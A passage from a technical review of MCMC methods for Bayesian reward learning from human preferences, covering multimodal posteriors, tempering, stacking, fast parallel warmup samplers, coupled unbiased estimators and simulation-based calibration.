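Mixtures have unidentified directions too. If half of the answers favour A over B, the population may be two people with firm, opposite tastes or many people who are indifferent. Myers and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhao and colleagues which guarantees, apart from special cases, that rankings of K options identify a mixture of M people if M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!. The guarantee therefore requires rankings of at least six options for two people and eight for five people. For pairwise comparisons it covers only one person,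 and some different mixtures produce the same comparison data.

Assuming a single reward function would avoid these problems by making the posterior log-concave again, but a posterior that is easy to sample isn't much use if the model is wrong. In simulations with two people and 15 rankings, the single-reward model's median error hardly changed as rankings were added, while the two-person model's error fell.

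A mixture can also require a much longer warmup. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) infer how many kinds of demonstrator produced 20 demonstrations on a grid, along with a reward for each kind. There were two kinds. After 300 sweeps through the data, a chain with their usual settings had sorted the demonstrations into three groups, which agreed with the true ones at 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A run of 500 sweeps found the two correct groups and scored 1. It took about 250 sweeps to settle on two groups, but the warmup was set at 100.

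They also spread the work over several processors and merged the results after each sweep. Agreement fell from 0.905 with two processors to 0.035 with 16, even though the error in the reward weights hardly changed. Their program treated two groups as the same only if their weights matched to within a millionth, so the merged result had far too many groups. Independent chains would need a similar matching step before anyone could average "the first group's reward" across them.

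### Neural reward models

A neural network has label switching built in, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten units therefore has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements of its weights. With the common ReLU activation, the output also stays the same if all the weights into a unit are multiplied by a positive number and those out of it are divided by the same number. These equivalent networks form a continuous curve, along which the posterior density varies only with the prior.

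These copies all represent the same reward function, so a chain doesn't need to visit all of them. But two chains in different copies will have different values for nearly every weight, so R-hat computed on the weights will be high even if both chains sample the same reward functions. This is another reason to compute R-hat on the rewards of movements. A network's posterior can also have peaks that correspond to different reward functions, and the chains do need to visit those.

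Sampling all the weights of a large network is possible but takes a lot of computation. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on image classifiers. They found that their chains mixed better in the networks' predictions than in the weights.

Brown and colleagues reduce computation by training a network on the demonstrations, freezing everything except the last layer, and sampling only that layer's 64 weights. The reward is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and the posterior would be log-concave again if a normal prior replaced the unit-length rule. However, the samples don't reflect uncertainty about the features. If the network failed to learn a feature that the person cares about, every sampled reward function will omit it. Brown and colleagues list detecting such omissions as future work.

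## What do many short chains report when the posterior has several modes?

A short chain that starts near one peak of a posterior usually ends near the same peak. Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025) explain in *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* that a chain has to make many downhill moves in a row to leave a peak. The Metropolis algorithm rejects some of these moves but accepts every proposal back uphill, so at each step the chain is more likely to return than to continue. Crossing becomes exponentially harder as the valley between two peaks deepens.

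A peak's basin is the set of points from which following the gradient uphill leads to that peak. If the chains are too short to cross between basins, the share of chains that end at a peak is roughly the share of the starting distribution in its basin, regardless of the peak's posterior probability. Running more chains only gives a more precise estimate of the basin's share of the starting distribution, not of the posterior probability.

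### Two more answers on the circle

In the circle example from the previous section, 20 pairs of contradictory answers about feature one left two equally high peaks, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the person then answers two questions whose options differ by one unit of feature two, and picks the option with more of it both times. The peak at (0, 1) is now e² (about 7.4) times as high as the other.

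A peak's probability depends on its width as well as its height, and the lower peak is slightly wider. Adding up the density numerically gives a probability of 86% that the person likes feature two and 14% that they dislike it. (The figures for this example are the author's own calculations.)

The next table shows results from Langevin chains after a warmup of T = 1. This is ample time for a chain to explore its own peak, but a chain at the lower peak takes about T = 16 on average to cross to the higher one.

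| | Share with a positive weight on feature two | Mean weight on feature two |
|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 86% | 0.69 |
| Chains started uniformly on the circle | 57% | 0.14 |
| All chains started at (0, 1) | 99% | 0.92 |
| All chains started at (0, −1) | 6% | −0.80 |

The basin of the higher peak covers only 54% of the circle, because the two new answers barely move its boundary. With uniform starts, the user would report a share of 57%, give or take 2 percentage points with 2,048 chains or 0.1 with a million. A longer warmup would help, but getting within one point of the true share takes about T = 50. If the person had given 40 contradictory pairs instead of 20, crossing between peaks would take about 50 times as long.

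The uniform start gives an overly cautious result, since it triples the estimated probability that the person dislikes feature two. Starting every chain at the best-fit point, (0, 1), makes the robot too confident, because it estimates a 14% risk at 1%. But the best-fit start gives the better estimate of the mean, so a user who needed only the mean might prefer it.

The overconfident result is harder to recover from. Suppose the robot considers asking a third question about feature two. Under the true posterior, the answer carries about 0.07 bits of information about the weights. The estimate from the uniform-start draws is 0.14 bits, so a robot using them is likely to ask, and the answer will help correct its beliefs. The estimate from the best-fit draws is about 0.005 bits, so a robot using those will probably ask about something else. It would also see little reason to ask permission.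 If an action has value w₂ to the person and interrupting them has value −0.01, the value of asking is 0.12 under the true posterior but only 0.008 under the best-fit draws.

Starting points have had the same effect in practice. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) samples the posterior of a small neural network whose weights settle into different polygon shapes. In one run, the proportion of samples that were hexagons depended mostly on how many chains had started as hexagons.

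### A benchmark with two modes

Margossian and colleagues included a 100-dimensional distribution with two modes in their tests of nested R-hat, the diagnostic that compares groups of chains with a shared starting point. The distribution mixes two normal distributions with weights 0.3 and 0.7, centred at −5 and 5 respectively in every coordinate. None of the 2,048 chains moved between the modes. The chains had not converged after 1,000 warmup iterations, and both the squared error and nested R-hat were large in every run.

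Somewhat more warmup wouldn't have helped. Halfway between the peaks, the log density is about 1,250 lower than at the peaks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo roughly conserves energy along each trajectory, and a chain exploring one of these modes typically has an energy of about 100, give or take 10, above the energy at that mode's peak, which is too little to cross a barrier of 1,250.

If half of the starting points lie in each basin, the estimated mean of every coordinate is about 0 instead of the true value of 2, and nested R-hat is about 5. Nested R-hat would be similarly high if the starting points happened to split 30 to 70, even though the estimated mean would be right. A high nested R-hat shows that the chains have not mixed, but it doesn't measure how much probability each mode should have.

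In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) show which chains disagree by computing R-hat for every pair and linking two chains if the value is below 1.05. When they sampled a distribution with two equal peaks, eight chains separated into linked groups of five and three. Ordinary R-hat was 5.7, which by itself could also have meant that all the chains were mixing poorly. They warn against reading a group's size as the posterior weight of its region. Their chains kept 1,000 draws each, so with very short chains one would probably have to compare superchains instead of single chains.

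### When every starting point misses a mode

Comparing chains can reveal a second mode only if some chain has visited it. Suppose 5% of the starting distribution lies in that mode's basin. The chance that all the starting points miss the basin is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, with 16 independent starting points, and about two in a million with 256. If they all miss it, nested R-hat can look perfect, however much posterior probability the missing mode holds.

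The number of superchains matters for detecting several modes, rather than the total number of chains, because all the chains in a superchain share a starting point. Margossian and colleagues argue that when R-hat fails on posteriors with several modes, the reason is often that there are too few distinct starting points, and less often that the starting points are too close together. In one experiment with 1,024 superchains, nested R-hat flagged a two-peaked distribution even when the starting distribution was narrower than their theory for a single peak requires. Someone who suspects several modes should therefore use a number of superchains near the top of their recommended range of 8 to 256.

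Some basins are too small for many short chains to find reliably. If a basin holds a millionth of the starting distribution, 2,048 separate starting points will all miss it 99.8% of the time. Such a basin can still contain much of the posterior probability if its peak is narrow and very high. Łatuszyński and colleagues note that narrow modes become harder to find as dimensions increase, and that there seems to be no satisfactory theory of how to find every basin.

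If every chain starts at the best fit, none starts in the other basins. On the circle, nested R-hat is about 1.6 with uniform starts, far above its threshold, but chains that all start at (0, 1) pass as easily as converged ones. Checking whether the average is still moving doesn't help much either, since only about 1% of these chains cross into another basin by T = 1.

### Flattening the posterior

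Tempering makes crossings easier by raising the posterior density to a power β between 0 and 1. This leaves the peaks where they are but makes the valleys between them shallower. On the circle, the lowest point between the peaks has 0.4% of the density of the higher peak, and tempering with β = 0.1 raises this to 57%.

Parallel tempering runs one chain at β = 1 and others at lower values, and regularly proposes that two neighbouring chains swap positions. If the chain with the higher power, β₁, is at x and the one with the lower power, β₂, is at y, it accepts the swap with probability

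min(1, [π(y) / π(x)]^(β₁ − β₂)),

where π is the posterior density. Take two chains on the circle, with β = 1 and β = 0.1. If the first is at the lower peak and the second at the higher, they always swap. In the opposite case, they swap with probability 7.4^(−0.9), or 17%. In the long run, this asymmetry gives the modes their correct shares in the β = 1 chain.

The method needs a suitable ladder of β values. If neighbouring values are too far apart, the algorithm rejects most swaps, and theory suggests aiming for an acceptance rate of about 23%. If the ladder has many levels, good positions take a long time to travel along it. The number of swap steps grows with the square of the number of levels in the basic method, and linearly in a newer version that alternates between two sets of swaps. Short chains are therefore less attractive here, because the warmup must last long enough for positions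 to travel the whole ladder, and a user who wants 2,048 independent draws after one short run needs 2,048 ladders.

Tempering also works badly when the modes have different widths, because flattening the posterior shifts probability from narrow modes to wide ones. Suppose two well-separated bell-shaped modes in 20 dimensions are equally probable, but one is half as wide as the other in every direction. At β = 0.1, the narrow mode has only about 1/260,000 of the wide mode's probability, so the chain that tempering relies on to find the narrow mode will almost never reach it.

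Łatuszyński and colleagues tested several methods on a distribution with two equally probable modes whose variances differed by a factor of two. An ordinary random-walk sampler was effectively stuck in one mode in four or more dimensions. Parallel tempering with five levels was accurate up to 32 dimensions, but at 64 its error rose sharply and it took 205 minutes. A method that first locates the peaks by optimisation and then proposes jumps between them was still accurate at 64 dimensions and took 25 minutes, but the optimisation needs starting points in the basin of every peak.

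### Reweighting many draws at once

Sequential Monte Carlo also works through a series of flattened distributions, but it carries a large population of draws from one to the next. A common version starts with draws from the prior and brings in the likelihood gradually, by raising it to a power β that increases from 0 to 1. Each stage has three parts:

1. Increase β slightly, and weight each draw by its likelihood raised to the power of that increase.
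2. Resample the draws in proportion to their weights, so that some disappear and others are copied.
3. Move every draw with a few MCMC steps.

The copying can add draws to a mode without any chain crossing a valley. On the circle, a single weighting is enough. Weighting 2,048 uniform starting points by their likelihood gives an estimate close to the correct 86%, and the weighted points are equivalent to about 500 independent draws. The likelihoods at the starting points are enough to correct the 57%, but a plain average over the chains doesn't use them.

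With many weights to learn, almost every draw from the prior has a negligible likelihood, so β has to rise gradually. Every important basin must also contain some draws at every stage, because resampling can only copy existing draws. In the 20-dimensional example, a population of 2,048 would probably contain no draws from the narrow mode at β = 0.1. If the MCMC steps didn't find that mode later, it would be missing from the final sample.

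Margossian and colleagues note that sequential Monte Carlo can handle distributions on which other MCMC methods fail, but that building a successful algorithm can be "far from trivial". *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, tried parallel tempering first and found that sequential Monte Carlo performed better on its model. This result comes from only one model and one implementation. Sequential Monte Carlo does suit parallel hardware, because every draw can move at the same time.

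*Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026) proposes confining each chain to its own region and estimating the regions' probabilities separately. The method also uses tempering, and it finds the probabilities by solving an eigenvalue problem. It therefore doesn't rely on rare crossings between modes, which give very noisy estimates of each mode's probability.

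### Stacking chains that don't mix

Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, leave the chains in their separate modes and change how much each one counts. They run many chains from widely spread starting points and, if there are many, group those that have settled in the same place. They then choose non-negative weights a₁, …, a_K for the K groups, adding up to one, that maximise

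Σᵢ log Σₖ aₖ pₖ(yᵢ | all the other data).

Here pₖ is the probability of observation yᵢ under group k when that observation is left out. For preference data, yᵢ would be one of the person's answers. The method estimates these probabilities from the existing draws, without rerunning the chains for each omitted answer.

The best weights depend on how well each group of chains predicts, and hardly at all on how many chains it contains. This is useful when chains get stuck in a mode with little posterior probability. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, four of eight chains ended in a spurious mode that swaps the model's two groups of data. There were 30 data points, two thirds of them expected to come from the larger group. If exactly 20 did, the spurious mode has only about 0.1% of the posterior probability by the author's calculation, but weighting the chains equally would give it half.

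*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes similar traps in a model of planetary motion. It recommends checking how well each mode fits the data and advises against "mindlessly discarding misbehaving chains."

Stacking requires each chain to explore its own mode well, and at least one chain to find each mode that matters. Yao and colleagues stress that its weights don't estimate posterior probability. On the circle, the mode at (0, 1) gives each of the two answers about feature two a probability of 0.72, while the other mode gives each 0.29. Both modes predict the answers about feature one roughly equally well, so stacking would give nearly all the weight to the mode at (0, 1). That may predict the next answer best. But a robot that used the stacked draws to judge the risk that the person dislikes feature two would be as overconfident as one that started every chain at the best fit.

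Yao and colleagues argue that prediction is the better goal when the model is wrong. They drew 100 data points from two equally likely clusters centred at −10 and 10, and fitted a model that allows only one centre. The exact posterior put almost all its probability near 10, although about half of the data came from the other cluster. Stacking gave the mode near 10 a weight of 0.52 and predicted new data much better than the exact posterior did.

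Stacking could help with answers from people who disagree, but only if the single-reward posterior has a separate peak for each group. The log-concave posteriors from the previous section have only one peak, so stacking would have no separate peaks to combine.

### Which modes matter

Many modes are harmless because they describe the same behaviour in different ways, as the copies with swapped annotators or hidden units do. Yao and colleagues see no need to visit every mode when the modes give the same predictions.

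In a pharmacology example from Gu and colleagues, a drug moves between the blood and two other compartments, and swapping those two compartments leaves the predicted blood concentrations unchanged. Three of eight chains found one ordering of the compartments and five found the other. R-hat was between 8 and 18 for the exchange rates but 1.002 for the rate at which the drug leaves the body, which is the same in both orderings. With several annotators, a user could similarly run the diagnostics on the expected share of annotators who prefer one movement to another.

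If a user does want the chains to visit all the relabelled copies, tempering can help. *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) tested samplers on three-component mixtures, whose labels can be arranged in six ways. When the components were well separated, the ordinary samplers stayed in one arrangement, but with parallel tempering they moved among the arrangements.

Harmless modes can also make short chains look better than they are. Myers and colleagues compared 100 chains of 20 iterations each, keeping only the last draw of each, with one chain of 2,000 iterations. The target was the narrow-necked posterior from the previous section, whose two equally probable regions differ only in which annotator is which. The short chains covered both regions far more evenly than the long one did. But any starting distribution that treats the annotators alike, such as the prior,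 splits the chains evenly by symmetry, and an even split is correct here. The comparison is therefore no evidence that short chains would get the proportions right when the modes have unequal probabilities.

Modes matter when they recommend different behaviour. Myers and colleagues asked people to rank the flights of a simulated lunar lander. Some rankings were for landing softly on the pad and others for staying in the air as long as possible, and the learning algorithm wasn't told which was which. The model's numbering of the two goals is arbitrary, but their probabilities matter a great deal if a robot has to act for one person without knowing which goal that person has. An average of the two reward functions could recommend a flight that suits neither goal.

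Even when the modes matter to the decision, sampling them in the wrong proportions may not change it. Suppose an action on the circle is worth +1 if the person likes feature two and −2 if they dislike it. The action is then worth taking if the probability that they like the feature is above two thirds. Under the true posterior, that probability is 86%, and the action is worth 0.59 on average. Chains started uniformly give 57%, so a robot using them would wrongly refuse, while a robot using chains started at the best fit would correctly act. If the action were worth −10 when the person dislikes the feature, the threshold would be 91%. The robot using uniform starts would then be right to refuse, and the one using best-fit starts would act and leave the person worse off by about 0.5 on average.

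## What can shorten warmup, remove the bias or measure it?

When many short chains are run, nearly all their iterations are warmup, so a sampler that warms up faster saves more time than anything else. Margossian and colleagues note that extra chains don't usually shorten warmup, but can if they pool information while the sampler tunes itself, a method called cross-chain adaptation.

### Tuning on all the chains at once

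Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works badly if its trajectories are so short that the chain hardly moves, or so long that they waste computation. A sampler running a single chain has to tune the length using that chain's past positions, which are few and unrepresentative early in the warmup. Running 2,048 chains provides 2,048 positions to tune from at each iteration.

ChEES-HMC, the sampler used in the tests of nested R-hat, uses them to choose one trajectory length for all the chains. Hoffman, Radul and Sountsov introduced it in *An Adaptive-MCMC Scheme for Setting Trajectory Lengths in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021). It looks for the length that minimises an estimate of how strongly successive squared values are correlated. Because all the chains use the same length, they don't have to wait for one another, as they do with the No-U-Turn Sampler on a GPU. ChEES-HMC also produced a larger effective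 sample size per gradient evaluation on most of the paper's tasks.

ChEES-HMC stops tuning after warmup, because a sampler that keeps adjusting to the chains' positions may no longer target the posterior. *Tuning-Free Generalized Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Hoffman and Sountsov, 2022) introduces MEADS, which can keep tuning throughout. The version in BlackJAX, a library of samplers, splits the chains into four groups by default and uses the positions in one group to set the parameters for the next. MEADS also carries over part of each chain's momentum between iterations instead of redrawing all of it.

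### Leaving out the accept-or-reject test at first

Both samplers use the accept-or-reject test from the start. The test rejects many proposals while the chains are far from the posterior, which slows them down when they have the farthest to go. Without the test, the chains move faster but settle on a slightly wrong distribution, and the error grows with the step size. The Late Adjusted Parallel Sampler (LAPS), from *Faster parallel MCMC*, therefore omits the test at first and turns it on once the chains are close to the posterior.

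In the first phase, LAPS takes large steps while the chains are far away and shortens them as they approach, which requires an estimate of how far away they are. For a single weight w, it computes

V = average over the chains of −(w − w̄) × (slope of the log posterior at w),

where w̄ is the chains' average. If the draws follow the posterior, V is 1. The estimate of the bias is (1 − V)², averaged over all the weights. LAPS then chooses the step size so that the error from omitting the test is about 2.5% of this estimate. It gauges that error from how well the simulation conserves energy. The variance of the energy error grows roughly as the sixth power of the step size, so reducing it to a 64th requires halving the steps.

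For a normal posterior, V is the variance of the draws divided by the posterior variance. In the uprightness example with chains started from the prior, V is 3.03 at T = 1 and 1.04 at T = 3. But V ignores an error in the mean. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.15, the chains start three standard deviations from the posterior mean with the same spread as the posterior, so V is 1 throughout and LAPS would take steps that are too small. (The values of V are the author's own calculations.) The paper acknowledges such cases and relies on the second phase to deal with them. LAPS starts that phase when the average square of every parameter fluctuates by less than 1% over the last fifth of the run, regardless of the bias estimate.

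The benchmarks used 4,096 chains and counted the gradient evaluations per chain needed to reach a set accuracy. Each parameter's error was the squared error in the average of its square, divided by the posterior variance of that square. Counting stopped when the largest of these errors fell below 0.01.

| Posterior | Parameters | No-U-Turn | ChEES-HMC | MEADS | LAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved ("banana") | 2 | 320 | 264 | 390 | 17 |
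| Normal, very unequal widths | 100 | 9,846 | 5,138 | 5,520 | 308 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 51 | 2,716 | 1,168 | 610 | 300 |
| Brownian motion | 32 | 2,159 | 600 | 410 | 206 |
| Item response | 501 | 1,162 | 537 | 790 | 185 |

LAPS started from the prior, while the other three first ran 100 optimisation steps, which are included in their counts. On a sixth problem, a model of stock-market volatility with 2,519 parameters, LAPS needed 1,325 evaluations and was again the fastest.

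LAPS saves time by running chains in parallel, but it does more total work. In a comparison with a slightly easier target, 256 LAPS chains needed 110 evaluations each on the logistic regression, or about 28,700 in total. The No-U-Turn Sampler needed 10,400 sequential evaluations.

Late adjustment doesn't always help. On the logistic regression, the problem most like a Bradley–Terry posterior, a version that used the test from the beginning needed 270 evaluations, slightly fewer than LAPS. On the item-response model, that version didn't reach the target within 2,000 evaluations without an initial optimisation, and needed 1,000 after one. LAPS is also efficient largely because it uses unusual dynamics that keep every chain's speed fixed. With more standard dynamics, it needed 650 evaluations on the item-response model, more than ChEES-HMC.

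The target in these benchmarks is also loose for so many chains. A squared error of 0.01 means an error of 0.1 posterior standard deviations, which is accurate enough to infer what a person wants. But the standard error with 4,096 independent draws is only 0.016 posterior standard deviations, so an estimate that meets the target could still be off by six standard errors. A trustworthy interval for the posterior mean would require longer chains.

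### Pairs of chains that cancel the bias

A faster warmup still leaves some bias. Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, remove it by running chains in pairs. Both chains, X and Y, have the same starting distribution and use the same sampler, but X is one step ahead. Their random numbers are linked so that at some point X lands exactly where Y is, and from then on Y repeats X's path one step behind. Let τ be the first iteration at which X_τ = Y_{τ−1}. The estimate from one pair is

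H = f(X_k) + Σ [f(X_t) − f(Y_{t−1})], summed from t = k + 1 to τ − 1.

The first term is an ordinary draw after k iterations of warmup, and the sum corrects its bias. Suppose k = 2 and X₂ = 1.1. At the next two iterations X is at 1.6 and 1.8, while Y, one step behind, is at 0.9 and 1.5. The chains then meet, so the only corrections are 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 and 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and H = 1.1 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.1. If the chains have met by iteration k + 1, the sum is zero.

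To see why this removes the bias, write the posterior mean as the expected value after k iterations plus all the later changes:

E f = E[f(X_k)] + Σ (E[f(X_t)] − E[f(X_{t−1})]), summed over every t > k.

This sum has infinitely many terms, so no chain can run long enough to compute them all. But Y has the same distribution as X at every iteration, so E[f(Y_{t−1})] can replace E[f(X_{t−1})] without changing the sum. Once the two chains meet, every later difference f(X_t) − f(Y_{t−1}) is zero, so the computation can stop there.

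Each pair's estimate is therefore centred on μ. The first term in the earlier formula for the expected squared error, (m − μ)² + v/M, becomes zero, so the average over M pairs converges to μ as M grows. Confidence intervals based on the scatter between pairs also become valid. This requires v to be finite, and Jacob and colleagues prove that it is when the chance of a late meeting falls exponentially.

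### Making the chains meet

Two independent chains with continuous weights would never land on exactly the same point. To let Metropolis chains meet, one can draw their two proposals jointly, so that each has the correct distribution but they coincide as often as possible. The proposals can coincide 62% of the time if the chains are one proposal standard deviation apart, and 5% of the time if they are four apart. Both chains then use the same random number to accept or reject, and they meet if both accept a shared proposal.

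Bringing the chains close together first is therefore important. In tests on strongly correlated normal distributions, Jacob and colleagues found that the meeting time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when proposals that didn't coincide were independent. The growth was closer to linear when one proposal was instead a mirror image of the other.

Log-concave reward posteriors are well suited to this, because two Langevin chains that share their random noise draw together, as in the earlier argument about warmup. Atchadé and Jacob describe a similar approach for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in their guide *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024). Giving both chains the same momentum brings them together, and occasional Metropolis steps let them meet exactly. Researchers have used this approach on logistic regression. Margossian and colleagues warn that this coupling is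 fast only when the sampler needs few small steps per trajectory, which rules out many posteriors that are much wider in some directions than in others. There is also no good way yet to couple samplers that are still tuning themselves, so a user of ChEES-HMC would have to fix the tuning in a pilot run.

### What slow meetings cost

Jacob and colleagues measured the effect on variance with two bell curves centred at −4 and 4, using jumps large enough to cross between them. The pairs met after 20 iterations on average, and 99% had met by iteration 105. The task was to estimate the probability of a value above 3, which is 0.421. In the table, each run averages the estimates H for every k from the first iteration to the last. (The standard errors are the author's own calculations.)

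| First iteration | Last iteration | Work per run, in iterations | Variance of one run | Standard error with 2,048 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 410 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 119 | 9.0 | 0.066 |
| 200 | 200 | 219 | 0.24 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 2,019 | 0.0053 | 0.0016 |

Without a warmup, the estimate is unbiased but too noisy to be useful, since its standard error of 0.45 is larger than the probability itself. Even at iteration 100, the few pairs that have not met contribute corrections large enough to make the variance 37 times that of an exact draw. By iteration 200, the variance is the same as for an exact draw. The method therefore still needs a warmup, but if the warmup is too short, the result is extra variance that the user can see instead of hidden bias.

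Atchadé and Jacob suggest running some pairs first, setting k to the 99% quantile of their meeting times, and continuing each run to about ten times k. They also recommend putting X k steps ahead instead of one, which reduces the number of corrections. These settings make the method nearly as efficient as ordinary MCMC, but the runs are no longer very short.

The user also has to wait for the slowest pair. If half of the remaining pairs meet every 20 iterations, the slowest of 2,048 takes about 240 iterations on average, and the slowest of a million takes about 415. Dropping the slow pairs would bring the bias back, because their estimates are systematically different. *GPU-Parallelization of Markov Chain Pool Decoding with Unbiased MCMC* (2026) runs the method on a graphics processor and also has to allow for a random completion time.

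Poorly chosen starting points can hide the problem completely. When Jacob and colleagues made the jumps smaller and started every chain near 10, almost all pairs settled around the curve at 4 and met within 35 iterations. The first 1,000 runs gave a 95% interval of 0.799 to 0.816, far above the true value of 0.421. In a few of a further 9,000 runs, one chain crossed to the other curve before the pair met, and the interval widened to between −0.353 and 1.595. Starting the chains from a wider spread of points gave an interval of 0.397 to 0.430, but with 20,000 iterations of warmup.

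The same thing could happen in preference learning with the sampler from Oh and colleagues, which proposes weights uniformly at random. Suppose both chains start at the best-fit weights, where they accept one proposal in 1,000, and there is no warmup. In 999 pairs out of 1,000, X rejects its first proposal, so it has already met Y and the estimate is the best-fit value. In the remaining pair, X moves away and Y takes about 1,000 iterations to join it, which adds about 1,000 corrections. The average is unbiased only because of these rare pairs. With 100 pairs, there is a 90% chance that none of them is of this kind, in which case every estimate is the same wrong number.

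Even when the chains meet quickly, some of the output points have negative weights, so they aren't a set of posterior draws, and an estimated probability can be below 0 or above 1. The method suits estimating the value of asking permission, which is an average over the posterior. It is awkward for choosing the next question, because the information in an answer depends on the logarithm of an estimated probability. Risk bounds are possible, but the estimated cumulative distribution can decrease, and Jacob and colleagues left confidence intervals for these bounds to future work.

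### Using meeting times to measure bias

Meeting times are also useful to someone who prefers ordinary chains. If X runs L steps ahead of Y, Atchadé and Jacob show that, after k iterations, the error in the probability of any event is at most the average of

max(0, ⌈(τ − L − k) / L⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take L = 50, k = 200 and 1,000 pairs. A pair that has met by iteration 250 contributes 0, one that meets in the next 50 iterations contributes 1, and one that meets in the 50 after that contributes 2. If 996 pairs fall into the first group, three into the second and one into the third, the average is 5/1,000. Any probability from chains with 200 iterations of warmup is then off by at most about half a percentage point, apart from random error in the average itself.

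Unlike R-hat, this bounds the bias in units a user can interpret, and it covers every event at once. The bound is too coarse for very rare events, such as the 0.003% chance that the uprightness weight is negative. It can also be far too low if all the chains start near the same mode, for the same reason that the interval around 0.8 was wrong.

### Starting from a fast approximation

Drawing the starting points from a normal distribution fitted to the posterior can also shorten warmup with any sampler. Fitting the distribution takes a fraction of the time that sampling does. Under Margossian and colleagues' condition, the approximation has to reduce the squared bias by a larger factor than the variance, or nested R-hat can fall below its threshold too early.

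The table compares starting distributions for the uprightness weight, whose posterior has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. It assumes 2,048 chains in groups of 128 but, for simplicity, a diagnostic without random error. (The figures are the author's own calculations.)

| Starting distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Warmup T at which the chains pass | Bias then, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
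| Prior | 0 | 2 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Good approximation | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Narrow approximation | 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| The same, widened | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The good approximation makes the squared bias 400 times smaller and the variance 44 times smaller, so it shortens warmup by a third and the test remains reliable. The narrow one makes the squared bias only 16 times smaller but the variance 400 times smaller. Although it is much closer to the posterior than the prior is, the chains pass the test with five times the bias. Widening the narrow approximation fixes this and still shortens warmup.

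The user doesn't know how far the approximation's mean is from the true one, and approximations can be far off, so it makes sense to widen the approximation generously. *Faster parallel MCMC* tried Pathfinder, the method for finding starting points mentioned earlier, on its six benchmarks, and Pathfinder failed to converge on four. On the logistic regression, its largest squared error was 21.5, an error of more than four posterior standard deviations. That model includes unknown scale parameters, which make it harder to approximate than a plain Bradley–Terry posterior with a normal prior.

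### Checking the sampler on simulated people

With simulated data, the true reward is known. Simulation-based calibration uses this to test the whole procedure, and *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) sets it out step by step. For the coffee robot, it could go as follows:

1. Draw the two weights of a simulated person from the prior.
2. Simulate that person's answers to 20 questions with the Bradley–Terry model.
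3. Run 99 chains on those answers, with the planned starting points and warmup, and keep one draw from each.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the true weight. This is its rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat for 1,000 simulated people and plot the ranks.

Given the answers, the true weight is a random draw from the posterior. If the chains also draw from the posterior, the true weight is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains how to read an uneven plot of the ranks. The ranks pile up in the middle if the draws are too spread out, and at both ends if the draws are too narrow. A lopsided plot means that the draws are biased. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) adds a 95% band to the plot to show how much unevenness to expect by chance.

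The check needs only 99 chains per person, rather than 2,048, because the warmup bias is the same with either number. It therefore takes 99,000 short chains, about as many as 48 ordinary runs of 2,048. With cross-chain adaptation, the tuning may depend on the number of chains, so fixing the tuning beforehand is safer. LAPS worked about equally well with any number of chains above 128 to 256.

This check easily detects chains that all start at the best-fit weights, which nested R-hat misses. In the earlier example with T = 0.25, a nominal 95% interval contained 78% of the posterior probability, so it would contain the true weight for about 780 of the 1,000 people. A correct 95% interval would contain it for 950, give or take 14.

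Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can completely miss a short warmup when the chains start from the prior. With no warmup, the draws and the true weight both come from the prior, so every rank is equally likely. *Posterior SBC* (2025) reports more generally that ranks of the parameters alone can't detect a posterior that ignores the data. A partial warmup can be just as hard to detect. If the 20 answers are replaced with one noisy measurement of the uprightness weight, precise enough to give a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, the ranks are exactly uniform at every T. The draws are too close to zero whether a person's weight is positive or negative, but over all the simulated people, the extra spread of the draws exactly offsets these errors in the ranks.

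The remedy in *Posterior SBC* is to rank the log-likelihood as well, meaning how well the weights explain the answers. Chains that have not finished warming up explain them worse than the true weights do. In the example with one measurement, the true weight should have a higher likelihood than a random draw 50% of the time. At T = 1 the figure is 75%, which 1,000 people would show beyond doubt. At T = 3 it is 52.4%, about 2.6 times the random error. At T = 4 it is 50.7%, which would go unnoticed, although the bias is then typically still about three standard errors for 2,048 chains. (These are the author's own calculations.)

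*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) used this kind of check on a closely related model, which the paper uses to infer utilities from language models' choices. It ran 999 simulations and found uniform ranks for the individual parameters. The paper warns that this doesn't prove the joint posterior is right. Two weights can each have the correct spread while their correlation is wrong, and the difference in reward between two movements would then be wrong too. A robot's designer should therefore rank that difference as well.

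The check also averages over simulated people drawn from the prior, so it can miss a failure that affects only unusual people. The two-peaked posterior on the circle came from 20 pairs of contradictory answers about one feature, which few simulated people would give. *Posterior SBC* proposes a version for the data at hand that draws the simulated truth from the posterior given the real answers. But those draws have to come from a sampler, and if it missed a mode, no simulated truth will lie there. Finally, the simulated people follow the assumed choice model exactly, so the check can't show whether real people do.

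### Comparing with one long run

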